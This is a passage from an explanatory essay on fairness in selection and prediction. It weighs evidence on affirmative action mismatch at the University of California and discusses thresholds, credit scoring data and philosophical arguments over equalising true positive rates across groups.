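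The model implies that less-prepared students do better in science at less selective campuses such as Santa Cruz and Riverside, while well-prepared students do better at Berkeley or UCLA. Minority students at the top campuses would therefore have been significantly more likely, on average, to graduate in science if they had gone to a lower-ranked campus. In other subjects, students at almost every level of preparation did better at the top campuses. So the paper supports mismatch in science but not a general claim that minority students should avoid selective colleges.

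These moves are simulated, and they depend on the assumption that applications and offers capture the important differences between students at different campuses. Two students with the same offers may choose different campuses for reasons that affect how well they do. The university also withheld students' sex, exact year of entry and exact test scores from the researchers, although it supplied a precise combined score for preparation.

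Arcidiacono and colleagues found in national data that science graduates of less selective colleges earned more than non-science graduates of more selective ones, so they suspect that some students did not know how demanding science would be. If they are right, telling applicants their chances of completing a science degree at each campus could reduce the problem without changing any cutoff. Other students might knowingly accept a lower chance of a science degree in return for a more prestigious degree.

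### What happened after California's ban

Proposition 209 let researchers observe an actual change instead of simulating one. Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, linked all freshman applicants to the University of California from 1994 to 2002 with college records nationwide and later wages in California. The main comparison, a *difference-in-differences*, takes the change in minority applicants' outcomes after the proposition passed and subtracts the change among white and Asian applicants with similar grades, test scores and high schools. This removes trends that affected everyone, such as the university's growing selectivity.

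| Outcome for minority applicants | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| Enrolling at Berkeley, UCLA or San Diego | −7.6 percentage points |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, all applicants | −0.7 points (95% interval: −1.7 to +0.3) |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, lowest quarter on the index | −4.3 points |
| Science degree | −1.0 point |
| Graduate degree | −1.3 points |
| Average wages between ages 24 and 34 | −5% |

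Several outcomes got worse after the ban. If mismatch had been common, the figures in the table should have been positive, because the ban sent minority students to colleges where their preparation was closer to their classmates'. The effect on students whose college changed was probably larger than the table shows, since its averages include many applicants who would have attended the same college anyway. The fall in wages came from Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no evidence that Black applicants earned less after the ban, although their degree outcomes worsened about as much and their smaller numbers make the wage estimate less certain.

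The wage result is less secure than the enrolment result. Minority applicants' wages were already falling relative to other applicants' before the ban, and the estimated effect depends on how one treats that trend. When Bleemer ranked applicants against slightly older college-educated workers of the same ethnicity, the earlier trend disappeared, but minority applicants still fell by about one percentile. White and Asian applicants are also an imperfect comparison group because some of them gained places through the ban. If they benefited from a place as much as minority applicants did, their gains would account for up to a fifth of each estimate.

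The ban also discouraged Black and Hispanic students from applying. The university received about 1,150 fewer applications a year from them, and almost 80% of the missing applicants would probably have got into at least one campus. The estimates leave out any losses these students suffered. Their absence could also have biased the comparison between those who did apply, but the results barely changed when Bleemer controlled for family background and for how likely students at each school were to apply.

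### Why the two California studies disagree

Arcidiacono and colleagues imagine transferring students from one University of California campus to another, whereas Bleemer studies what happened after the ban. Minority students who missed out on Berkeley went to less selective campuses and took the places of weaker minority applicants, many of whom then went to less selective colleges outside the system. Bleemer finds that the whole fall in bachelor's degrees occurred among the applicants with the lowest scores. A student at Berkeley might therefore have done better in science at Riverside, even though a student at Riverside would have been worse off outside the University of California.

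The studies also conflict over students who stayed. Bleemer used transcripts from five campuses to examine introductory courses in chemistry, biology, physics and computer science. Before the ban, minority students' test scores ranked 7.3 percentile points lower within their classes than those of other students with similar preparation, because they attended more selective campuses. The ban raised their average rank by about 4 points, but their grades did not improve, and they were no more likely to continue to the next course. The 95% interval for the change in the continuation rate runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 3.5, which is small compared with the original gap of 11.2 points between minority students and everyone else. Earlier preparation accounted for that gap.

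This weakens the case for mismatch in science, but it does not fully test the claim about the least-prepared students at the top campuses. A shift of 4 percentile points is small compared with a move from Berkeley to Riverside, and the transcripts do not cover UCLA or San Diego.

Researchers also disagree about graduation rates. *Affirmative action and university fit*, an earlier paper by Arcidiacono, Aucejo, Hotz and Patrick Coate, found that minority students' graduation rate rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban and attributed 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to better matching. The rate among enrolled students would be expected to rise even without better matching, because the ban kept out some of those least likely to graduate. Similarly, the college with 600 places would raise its L students' pass rate from 61% to 80% by returning to a common threshold, without improving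 anyone's chance of passing. The paper's adjustment for changes in who enrolled relied on coarse categories for test scores and grades, and Bleemer reports that the matching effect disappears with exact scores.

Bleemer's evidence is stronger on how a ban affects the people who used to benefit from lower cutoffs, because it follows all applicants through a real policy change, including those who left the university system. That also makes it the better guide to what the 2023 ruling may do in other states, though students who miss out there have different alternatives. The narrower claim that some of the least-prepared science students at Berkeley and UCLA would have been more likely to finish a science degree elsewhere is still plausible.

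### Applicants who lost their places

Bleemer also estimated what white and Asian applicants lost while the preferences were in force. In 1996 and 1997, Berkeley admitted nearly all of these applicants who scored above a certain index cutoff and about half of those just below it. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff were almost equally strong, so differences in their later lives should reflect the extra chance of going to Berkeley. This design is more convincing than the Indian comparison because it focuses on people very close to the cutoff.

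About a third of the applicants admitted because they cleared the line enrolled. Most of them would otherwise have gone to UCLA, San Diego or a university in another state, which were about as good for later wages on average. Bleemer detected no difference in graduate study or in wages in their early thirties, although the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate benefit from Berkeley. The results were similar at Davis, a less selective campus, but the applicants on the two sides of the line there may not have been fully comparable.

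For minority applicants, by contrast, the ban reduced annual wages in their early thirties by more than $2,000. Bleemer therefore argues that the preferences gave places to the people who benefited most, which raised total earnings as well as redistributing them. The estimates for the two groups come from different methods, because Berkeley had no equally sharp cutoff for minority applicants. The applicants at Berkeley's cutoff also had unusually good alternatives, so someone displaced in turn from a less selective campus could have lost more.

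The result is the opposite of the one in India, where displaced applicants appeared to lose more than the new students gained. The alternatives open to displaced applicants may explain part of the difference. In the Indian state, applicants who missed a government engineering place typically took a less prestigious degree such as commerce, went to a two-year technical school or paid for a private college. In California, displaced applicants could study the same subject at a university of similar quality.

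Students displaced from selective universities in Texas also had good alternatives. The state's Top Ten Percent rule guarantees places at public universities to the best students in each high school, which in effect lowers the admission threshold for students at weaker schools without using race. Black, Denning and Rothstein studied the students the rule displaced, and Bleemer cites their work as evidence that such students did not lose much. Bleemer also cites a study of elite universities in Chile, which found that only students from high-income families received the largest returns. Moving places to poorer students there could therefore reduce total earnings.

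### How these schemes compare with equal opportunity

None of these schemes tried to equalise TPRs, so each could have lowered the cutoff too far for equal opportunity or not far enough. In the California data, we can count a student as "qualified" for Berkeley if they would graduate from it within five years, and count enrolment as selection. Arcidiacono and colleagues' figures then give a PPV of 68.4% for minority students and 85.9% for others. The earlier identity implies that, if the TPRs were equal, minority students would have 1.26 times (85.9/68.4) as many places per qualified applicant as other students. To find out whether Berkeley's preferences did more or less than this, we would need to know how many of the people it rejected in each group would have graduated.

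We can't answer that question from the lower PPV either. Riverside gave minority applicants no preference, since it accepted everyone who met the university's basic requirements. Yet 59.2% of its minority students graduated within five years, compared with 63.0% of the others. Even complete records of what rejected applicants did next would only partly fill the gap. Bleemer followed them to other colleges, but someone who graduates from Riverside might not have graduated from Berkeley, and the dispute over mismatch is about whether the college itself changes a student's chances.

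## When better information or better labels make a lower threshold unnecessary

An institution that could recognise more of L's qualified members would have less need to lower their threshold. By Reich's theorem, better prediction for L is the only alternative to over-representing it, and Reich tested such improvements on survey data. The theorem does not cover the case where the records wrongly list qualified members of L as unqualified. An apparently lower threshold may then only correct that error.

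### Reich's experiment with household data

Reich used the US Census Bureau's nationally representative Survey of Income and Program Participation. An adult counted as qualified if they paid their rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014, so paying household bills was a proxy for repaying a loan. Group L was again the less educated 45% of the sample, and the basic score came from a logistic regression on assets, debt and income.

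The simulated lender's profit is TP − k × FP, where TP is the number of good loans, FP is the number of bad loans, and k is the loss on a bad loan relative to the gain on a good one. Reich varied k, which changes the break-even probability, and compared three schemes.

| | Blind prediction | Affirmative action | Affirmative information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Three predictors for everyone | The same | The same for H, many more variables for L |
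| Thresholds | One, set for profit | Separate, set to equalise the TPRs | Set for profit |
| L's TPR | Below H's | Rises | Rises further, except at the lowest k |
| H's TPR | Above L's | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Profit | Baseline | Lower for many values of k | Higher for every k |

Under affirmative action, H's TPR fell and L's rose until the two were equal, because giving up some loans in H was cheaper for the lender than lowering L's threshold far enough to match H's original TPR. The lender also tended to make fewer good loans in total than under blind prediction. With the richer data it made more good loans, and the number of bad loans was similar in all three schemes.

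The comparison favours affirmative information somewhat, since only that scheme gets new data. A lender with the richer scores could also set separate thresholds, and might have to, because the scheme does not guarantee equal TPRs. The profit figures also exclude the cost of the data, as Reich acknowledges.

Reich also cautions that better data may help less when thresholds are low. Better data can even lower L's TPR. As in the earlier example, a lender with a threshold of 0.3 lends to everyone in L if it cannot tell them apart. Once it learns the three scores in the original table, it refuses the 530 people at 0.2. The lender gains, but 106 of those people would have repaid, so L's TPR drops from 100% to 71.4%.

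### What counts as better information

The last example is consistent with the idea that information helps, because the lender also made fewer loans. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, hold the number of loans fixed. They call a calibrated score a *refinement* of an older one if, among people with the same old score, the new scores average to that old score. They prove that at any fixed selection rate, a refinement never lowers the TPR or the PPV and never raises the FPR.

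In the lender's original table, for example, suppose new data split L's 370 applicants at 0.5 into 185 at 0.8 and 185 at 0.2. L now has 285 people at 0.8. The table compares lending to those 285 people with making 285 loans under the old score, which means choosing some of the borrowers by lot from the people at 0.5.

| 285 loans in L | Old score | Refined score |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 46.5% | 61.5% |
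| FPR | 17.9% | 9.1% |
| PPV | 60.5% | 80.0% |

The refinement also makes equal opportunity cheaper for the lender. At the earlier prices, equalising the TPRs cost it 185 of its 600 units. With the refined score, it earns 785 units at a common threshold and 715 with equal TPRs, a cost of 70. Garg and colleagues argue that fairness often appears costly because there is too little information about one group. But the most profitable way to equalise the TPRs is now to refuse about 70 people in H who score 0.8, which leaves both TPRs at 61.5%, below the 71.4% that the lower threshold produced.

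To raise L's TPR, affirmative information has to identify good borrowers among the applicants the lender now rejects. Suppose the new data had instead split L's 530 applicants at 0.2 into 265 at zero and 265 at 0.4. The lender would know more about L, but nobody would cross the break-even point of 0.6, and L's TPR would stay at 21.6%. Learning who will default also saves a strict lender nothing if it was going to refuse those people anyway.

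### Thin files or weak models

Researchers disagree about whether a lender needs new data or only a better model. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to mortgage and demographic records. They then measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted later defaults among mortgage applicants. The score's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults, was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

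Blattner and Nelson found that the gap in the precision of credit scores between groups came mainly from the data. Training separate models for each group, giving smaller groups more weight and using machine learning with hundreds of variables barely narrowed it. About half of the gap came from differences in the credit files, such as few loans, a short history or a past default. They then estimated a model of mortgage lending in which the lender sees both a credit score and other signals. In that model, making the score equally precise for every group cut the difference in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom the lender had been wrong to refuse, given their probability of repaying.

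Thin credit files also stay thin, because people who are refused credit do not build up a record of repaying it. A loan made below the usual threshold therefore adds to the borrower's file, a benefit that does not appear in the lender's accounts.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about models. They trained a model combining a neural network with decision trees on Experian credit files, using only information legally allowed in credit scores. Its improvements over a conventional score were largest for the groups that score had served worst.

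| AUC | Conventional score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Areas with a Black and Hispanic majority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other areas | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The new model shrank the gap between income groups from 13 points to 5 and the gap between areas from 6 to 3. Low-income people who did not default rose about six percentiles in the ranking. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the improvement to the model's better handling of thin files and past defaults.

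The two studies are hard to reconcile fully, but they cover different people. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, whereas most of Albanesi and Vamossy's results cover everyone with a credit file. When Albanesi and Vamossy looked only at people matched to mortgage records, Black and Hispanic borrowers dropped about one percentile relative to the conventional score. A better model may therefore help minority borrowers less in the mortgage market than elsewhere. Improving the model is still the natural first step because it needs no new data. Meursault and colleagues also found that a better model raised profit by more than equalizing TPRs reduced it. But some gap remained in both studies, and no model of credit files can help people without one.

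### Collecting more data on one group

The variables that Reich added for L include food security, family structure and participation in social programmes. A US lender could not put all of these in a credit score, because Regulation B's ban on protected characteristics covers marital status and income from public assistance. According to Albanesi and Vamossy, the scores that lenders buy leave out even more, including salary, occupation, employment history, age and location. A real lender may therefore be unable to earn some of the profit in Reich's simulation.

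A second legal difficulty is that the simulated lender must know each applicant's group, because it scores L with one model and H with another. This is not a problem when the groups are defined by education. If they were defined by race, the lender would be using race to assess applicants, much like Bent's imaginary city that weights its promotion tests differently by race. Kim argues that collecting better data on Black applicants discriminates against nobody, but this argument supports collecting the data more clearly than it supports using separate models.

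In a safer design, the lender asks every applicant the same extra questions and puts the answers into one model. The lender can still choose questions that matter most for people with thin files, such as whether they have paid their rent on time. But the answers will also reveal more of H's good borrowers, so the gap may narrow by less than in Reich's experiment.

Affirmative information also reduces the privacy of the people it is meant to help. Members of L would have to tell a lender whether they had run short of food, while the lender would judge members of H on their assets, debts and income alone. Making the questions optional only partly solves this. Applicants with reassuring answers have the most reason to give them, so the lender may come to treat an unanswered question as a bad sign.

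### When the records understate L's success

All of this assumes that the records correctly show who turned out well. Suppose instead that an employer trains a model on a manager's ratings of past workers, and the manager rated half of the good workers in L as poor. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that requiring equal opportunity can then make the model more accurate.

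In an invented case that meets their conditions, group H has 2,000 past workers and group L has 1,000. Half of each group had strong application files. Of the people with strong files, 80% were good workers, compared with 20% of those with weak files.

| File | H: workers | H: good | L: workers | L: truly good | L: rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Weak | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 100 | 50 |
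| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |

The base rate is 50% in both groups, but it appears to be 25% in L. Only 40% of L's workers with strong files have good ratings, so a model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will reject everyone in L.

| Rule | Mistakes according to the ratings | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong files in H, nobody in L | 650 | 900 |
| Accept strong files in both groups | 750 | 600 |
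| Reject everyone | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| Accept everyone | 1,750 | 1,500 |

Equal opportunity excludes the first rule, which has a TPR of 80% in H and zero in L. Of the remaining rules, accepting strong files in both groups leads to the fewest apparent mistakes. Under this rule, the employer makes 100 more apparent mistakes than under the first rule, but 300 fewer actual mistakes.

This works because the manager's errors were unrelated to the files. Half of L's good workers with strong files lost their good rating, and so did half of those with weak files. Of those who kept it, 80% have strong files, the same share as among all of L's good workers. The TPR calculated from the ratings is therefore correct even though the base rate is wrong. But the FPR for accepting L's strong files comes out at 40% (300/750) when the true figure is 20%, so requiring equalised odds would rule out the best policy.

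Judged by the ratings, the employer seems to accept people in L with a 40% chance of being good but require a higher chance in H. In fact, everyone it accepts has an 80% chance. If it corrected the ratings, a common threshold of 0.5 would select the same people. In this example it could do that by counting each good rating in L three times, but it would need to know how the ratings went wrong. Blum and Stangl show that this reweighting can fail if some of L's records are also missing, while equal opportunity can still work.

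Write r for L's share of the people in the data, η for the chance that the best guess about someone is wrong and ν for the share of L's good workers with a wrong rating. If no records are missing, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

With r = 1/3, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.33. It would fall to −0.04 if L made up four-fifths of the data, and rejecting everyone would then appear to make the fewest mistakes of any rule with equal TPRs. So H has to be large enough for its accurate ratings to outweigh L's.

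Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also derive exact conditions for demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl dismissed because it fails when good workers in L are missing from the data. Demographic parity would work in the example, where nobody is missing. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to cases where some people are harder to predict than others, and to any population if the model may leave uncertain cases undecided.

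The extensions still make the demanding assumption that the best rule already gives both groups equal TPRs on the true outcomes. Suppose only 300 of L's 1,000 workers had strong files, with the same 80% and 20% chances as before. L would then have 380 good workers, and the best rule would accept 240 of them, a TPR of 63% against 80% in H. Equal opportunity would push the employer away from that rule, however bad the ratings were. Sharma and Deshpande also find that recovery can fail when the distortion repeats over many rounds of data collection, and consider these models too simple to represent real historical bias.

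### Biased evaluators and unequal noise

Even when the records are accurate, the people reading applications can misjudge L candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model a hiring committee that underestimates every L candidate's potential by a factor of β. They ask when it helps to reserve one interview place for L, as American football's Rooney Rule does for minority candidates for head coach.

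In their main model, both groups have the same distribution of potential, with a few candidates far better than the rest. Take a version in which the second-best of many H candidates is on average half as good as the best. Suppose the committee has two places and ranks everyone in H above everyone in L. If L has a fraction α as many candidates as H, its best candidate is on average √α times as good as H's best. Reserving a place for L replaces H's second-best candidate with L's best, so it raises the finalists' average quality if √α is above one half, or α above a quarter.

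A milder bias makes the rule less likely to help, because the committee's preference for H is then more often justified. By the paper's formula, if the groups are equally large, the rule raises the expected quality of the finalists when the committee values L's candidates at less than about 54% of their true potential. If L has 36 candidates for every 100 in H, that figure drops to about 21%. When the committee values L's candidates at more than these percentages, the rule lowers expected quality.

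Evaluators may also be fair on average but judge one group less precisely. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020), both groups have the same true quality, and the selector takes the candidates with the highest estimates. When it selects fewer than half of the candidates, it takes too many from the group with noisier estimates, because more of that group's members get very high scores by luck.

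Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two equally large groups. The selector measures quality exactly in one group and with noise of variance 3 in the other, and picks the top tenth overall.

| Rule | Share selected, precise group | Share selected, noisy group | Average quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimates | 3% | 17% | 0.96 |
| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 1.32 |
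| Highest expected quality, allowing for noise | 17% | 3% | 1.44 |

Equal selection rates give better results than a selector who ignores the noise, but worse results than one who knows about it and discounts the noisy estimates, as a calibrated score does. Emelianov and colleagues prove the improvement for their model. Their follow-up, *On fair selection in the presence of implicit and differential variance* (2022), proves that when the selector knows the noise levels, equal selection rates lower quality by a limited amount. The gain over ignoring the noise also depends on the groups having similar average quality. In the example, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations in either direction would turn it into a loss.

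This is a weaker argument for lower thresholds than it first appears. If L is the noisier group, as in Blattner and Nelson's credit data, the rule *raises* L's threshold in a selective setting. It would help L only if the selector judged L more precisely than H or selected more than half of the candidates.

### Telling the cases apart

If an institution has accurate outcomes for everyone, it can distinguish most of these cases by comparing outcomes with its original scores or ratings.

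| Cause of L's lower TPR | What accurate outcomes would reveal |
|---|---|
| Base rates differ | People with the same score do equally well in both groups, and L has fewer high scores |
| Too little information about L | The same, but L's scores also bunch around its base rate |
| Evaluators mark L down | Members of L do better than members of H with the same rating |
| Evaluators ignore unequal noise | Outcomes rise less steeply with the rating in the noisier group |

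The first two causes often occur together, and the second is hard to establish. As Garg and colleagues point out, bunched scores may mean that the institution lost information about L or that L's outcomes are inherently less predictable. The institution can collect extra data on a random sample of L and see whether the scores spread out. If they do, information was missing. If they don't, L's outcomes may be less predictable, or the institution may have collected the wrong data.

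Blattner and Nelson substitute other evidence for the missing outcomes of rejected mortgage applicants. They look at how these applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. They also study the extra loans that banks make just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely then, so these loans show how applicants near the threshold turn out. If these marginal applicants default much more often than the average borrower, the lender's information is good at separating risks.

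Neither method helps if the recorded outcomes are wrong. In the employer's data, a score of 0.4 for L's strong files passes every calibration test, because 40% of those workers have good ratings. The same ratings would appear if the manager had been fair and only a quarter of L's workers were good, so the employer cannot tell from the ratings whether the manager was fair. Accepting L's strong files raises accuracy in L from 50% to 80% in the original case, but lowers it from 75% to 65% if the manager was fair.

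Blum and Stangl note that the share of wrong labels can be calculated by comparing the groups' recorded base rates, but this assumes that the true rates are equal. Kleinberg and Raghavan make a similar assumption to estimate a committee's bias from its past hires. In the version of their model above, with equal numbers of candidates in each group, a committee that hires from L one year in five would appear to value L's candidates at half their potential. An unbiased committee would produce the same record if L's candidates really had half the potential.

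The employer therefore needs evidence from outside its own records. It could have a second assessor rate a sample of workers without knowing the first ratings or, where possible, the workers' group. Alternatively, it could compare the ratings with a direct measure of output. Blum and Stangl cite evidence from criminal justice that groups that commit some offences at similar rates are arrested for them at very different rates. That supports treating part of the recorded gap for those offences as an error, but it has little bearing on loan defaults, where the lender can count the missed payments.

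## Whether equal true positive rates are the right aim

A lender with accurate records and no prospect of better data can equalise the true positive rates (TPRs) only by giving the groups different thresholds. The usual argument that fairness gives it a reason to do so has four steps:

- People who are equally qualified should have equal chances of selection, whatever their group.
- A group's TPR measures the chance that its qualified members have.
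- If L's TPR is lower than H's, equally qualified people therefore have unequal chances, which is unfair.
- So the lender has a reason to lower L's threshold.

Even if fairness gives a lender a reason to equalize true positive rates, the lender's losses or the harm to borrowers who default could outweigh that reason. Critics deny that fairness gives the lender any such reason.

### Equal outcomes and equal prospects

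In the definition of the TPR, two people are equally qualified if both would repay. But "equally qualified" can also mean that they look equally likely to repay on everything the lender knows when it decides. In that sense, an applicant from L and an applicant from H who both score 0.5 are equally qualified, and the principle of equal chances supports a common threshold. Lowering L's threshold to 0.5 violates that principle, because the lender then accepts the applicant from L and refuses the one from H.

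The lower threshold doesn't give equal chances to all good borrowers either, as the loans at each score show.

| Score | H's good borrowers who get loans | L's good borrowers who get loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 of 400 | 80 of 80 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 100 | 185 of 185 |
| 0.2 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 106 |
| All | 400 of 560 (71.4%) | 265 of 371 (71.4%) |

The averages match only because the lender favours L at 0.5, which offsets H's larger share of good borrowers at 0.8. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between equalising results across groups and treating similar individuals alike.

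Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, suspects that equal error rates appeal to us because we picture cases without uncertainty. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but have only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each of the 150 people, man or woman, the same 20% chance of missing out. The lender can't hold a lottery among good borrowers because it doesn't know who they are. It can lend to more of them in L only by also lending to people who will default.

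One reply is that fairness can depend on facts the decision-maker doesn't know. A jury doesn't know which defendants are innocent, but it still seems wrong for some innocent defendants to face a higher risk of conviction than others. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman cites Di Bello and O'Neil's defence of this view. Lending differs in that a defendant is already innocent or guilty at the trial, whereas a loan applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted. Hellman notes that it is unclear what counts as an error when a score gives the probability of a future event.

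### Long's two classes

Long also challenges the claim that a group's rate measures its members' chances. In one example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and each paper deserves either an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
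| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of deserving papers that miss an A | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that students who deserve an A are four times as likely to get a B in section 2 as in section 1. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish to be in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the paper the same way there. Long argues that members of a group can't complain that an inequality is unfair to them if it gives them no reason to prefer belonging to the other group.

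Long's argument is about false positive rates, and a "positive" in this example is a B, the unwelcome result. If papers that deserve an A count as qualified and papers that get an A count as selected, the same figures are TPRs of 90% and 60%. The argument therefore also applies to equal opportunity, and Long says that similar arguments apply to false negative rates.

In a variation, the teacher grades section 1 more harshly and gives it 12 Bs, 3 of them by mistake. A student should now prefer section 2, even though only 15% of section 1's deserving papers miss an A, compared with 40% of section 2's. As with police searches, the group with the worse average doesn't always face the tougher standard.

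In lending, the lender accepts everyone with a score of 0.8 at the common threshold and refuses everyone else. An applicant's chance of a loan therefore depends on their file, and no member of L has a 21.6% chance. A good borrower in L with a score of 0.5 would still be refused if they moved to H with the same file.

But this comparison holds the file fixed, and being in L may be part of the reason the file is weak. Someone who had grown up with the income and assets typical of H might well have scored 0.8. Long's argument shows that the lender holds both groups to the same standard, but it doesn't show that a good borrower is no worse off for belonging to L. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) discusses the view that race can't be reduced to a single variable, because it is tied to the social conditions an algorithm responds to. On that view, it makes little sense to imagine changing someone's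 race while leaving the rest of their file unchanged.

Long's other main objection is that equalising error rates can hurt the disadvantaged group. Suppose a government wants to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. In the Broward County data, Black defendants have the higher rearrest rate, so they are group H here. Equal false positive rates would require a stricter threshold for them than for white defendants at the same risk. Equal TPRs would normally require this too, because H usually has the higher TPR at a common threshold.

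Long would allow different thresholds if mistakes harmed one group more than the other. If wrongful detention did more damage to Black defendants, for example, a court should require stronger evidence before detaining them. That reason would hold even if the base rates were equal, because it depends on the harm each mistake does.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal TPRs even when base rates are equal. In his example, everyone receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor predicts heads if the labelled chance is above one half. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

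| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |

The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the best available information, so it doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, all except calibration. Raising room B's true positive rate to 90% would require predicting heads for three-quarters of the people whose coins will probably land tails. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, though violating one may be evidence that something is wrong.

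*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that the coin example is unlike most predictions about people. A coin can be tossed repeatedly, so its label describes that coin alone, but a court can't release the same defendant repeatedly and has to rely on how similar people behaved. The paper argues that this may infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual, so such predictions may have to meet further conditions to be fair, possibly including equal error rates.

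Hedden partly anticipates this with a version in which real people, such as borrowers, are randomly assigned to the two rooms. The predictions now come from other people's data, but they still don't seem unfair to anyone because of their room. A stronger reply is that the random draw gives every good borrower the same chance of being in either room. Any gap between the rooms is bad luck, whereas L's good borrowers have weaker files for systematic reasons.

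Some defenders of equalised odds instead redefine "qualified" to mean having a high enough real chance of success at the time of the decision, whether or not anyone can discover that chance and whatever happens later. In the coin example, the qualified people are those whose coins favour heads. The predictor identifies all of them in both rooms, so both TPRs are 100% and the counterexample no longer works.

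The same redefinition changes the lender's case. Suppose that an applicant counts as a positive only if their real chance of repaying is at least 0.6, the lender's break-even probability, and that the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 match people's real chances. The TPRs at the common threshold then depend on the real chances of the people who score 0.5.

| Real chances of people with a score of 0.5 | H's TPR | L's TPR |
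|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 500/500 = 100% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 500/600 = 83% | 100/285 = 35% |

In the first row, the lender has missed nobody, and the people at 0.5 who later repay are lucky. In the second, 185 people in L are very likely to repay, but the lender's data don't identify them. To match H's TPR, the lender would have to lend to about 275 of L's 370 applicants at 0.5.

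This is the more defensible version of equal opportunity because it distinguishes what the lender fails to find out from what nobody could know. But it is hard to apply. Half of the people at 0.5 repay in both rows, so the lender can't tell from past loans alone which row describes its applicants. If it suspects the second, it has at least as much reason to look for better data as to lower the threshold.

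### Unequal error rates as evidence

Hellman takes a position between Long's and ProPublica's. In Hellman's view, equal predictive values bear on what we should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness concerns how we treat them. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (one minus the TPR) in each group, which should reflect how bad each mistake is. Airport security searches many innocent travellers to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. If the ratio differs between groups in the same setting, the institution may be weighing its mistakes differently for each group.

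At the common threshold, the lender's ratio is 0.80 in H (22.7%/28.6%) and 0.04 in L (3.2%/78.4%). The lender applies the same standard to both groups, but differences in their scores make it seem far more worried about bad loans in L. Hellman accepts that the measure can mislead like this and treats a difference as a reason to investigate, not as unfairness in itself. Equalising the TPRs doesn't equalise the ratios either. With L's threshold at 0.5, its ratio is 1.14, which would make L appear to be the favoured group.

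An investigation could find that the data are biased, or that the algorithm is *compounding injustice*. Hellman's example is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because abuse victims reoffend more often. The prediction may be accurate, but the prisoner suffers a second time for a wrong that somebody else committed. A lender would do something similar if it counted a lack of assets against L's members, and they had few assets because banks had unjustly refused their parents loans.

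*Evidence Without Injustice* objects that this idea condemns too much. It compares a predictive policing algorithm with one that processes video. The two seem morally different, but both respond to crime rates that past injustice helped to produce, so Hellman's account would count against both.

Fleisher's *Fairness Criteria as Evidence* treats statistical criteria as evidence of fairness or unfairness, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. This view is easier to defend than the claim that gaps in true positive rates are unfair in themselves, but it gives those gaps less weight. When base rates differ, both fair and unfair predictors will usually produce a gap, so a gap is only weak evidence of unfairness. Long points out that if every such gap counts as bias, almost every predictive process is biased.

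The size of the gap between groups' true positive rates (TPRs) can be more informative. If the scores are calibrated, the lender can use them to calculate the expected TPRs at any threshold. A gap larger than the calculated one would suggest that the scores are wrong or that loan officers are departing from the threshold. Hellman proposes reducing the harm that mistakes cause and predicting more accurately. Hellman thinks US law often lets an algorithm use race to decide which other facts are relevant, but not to apply different cutoffs by race.

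### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

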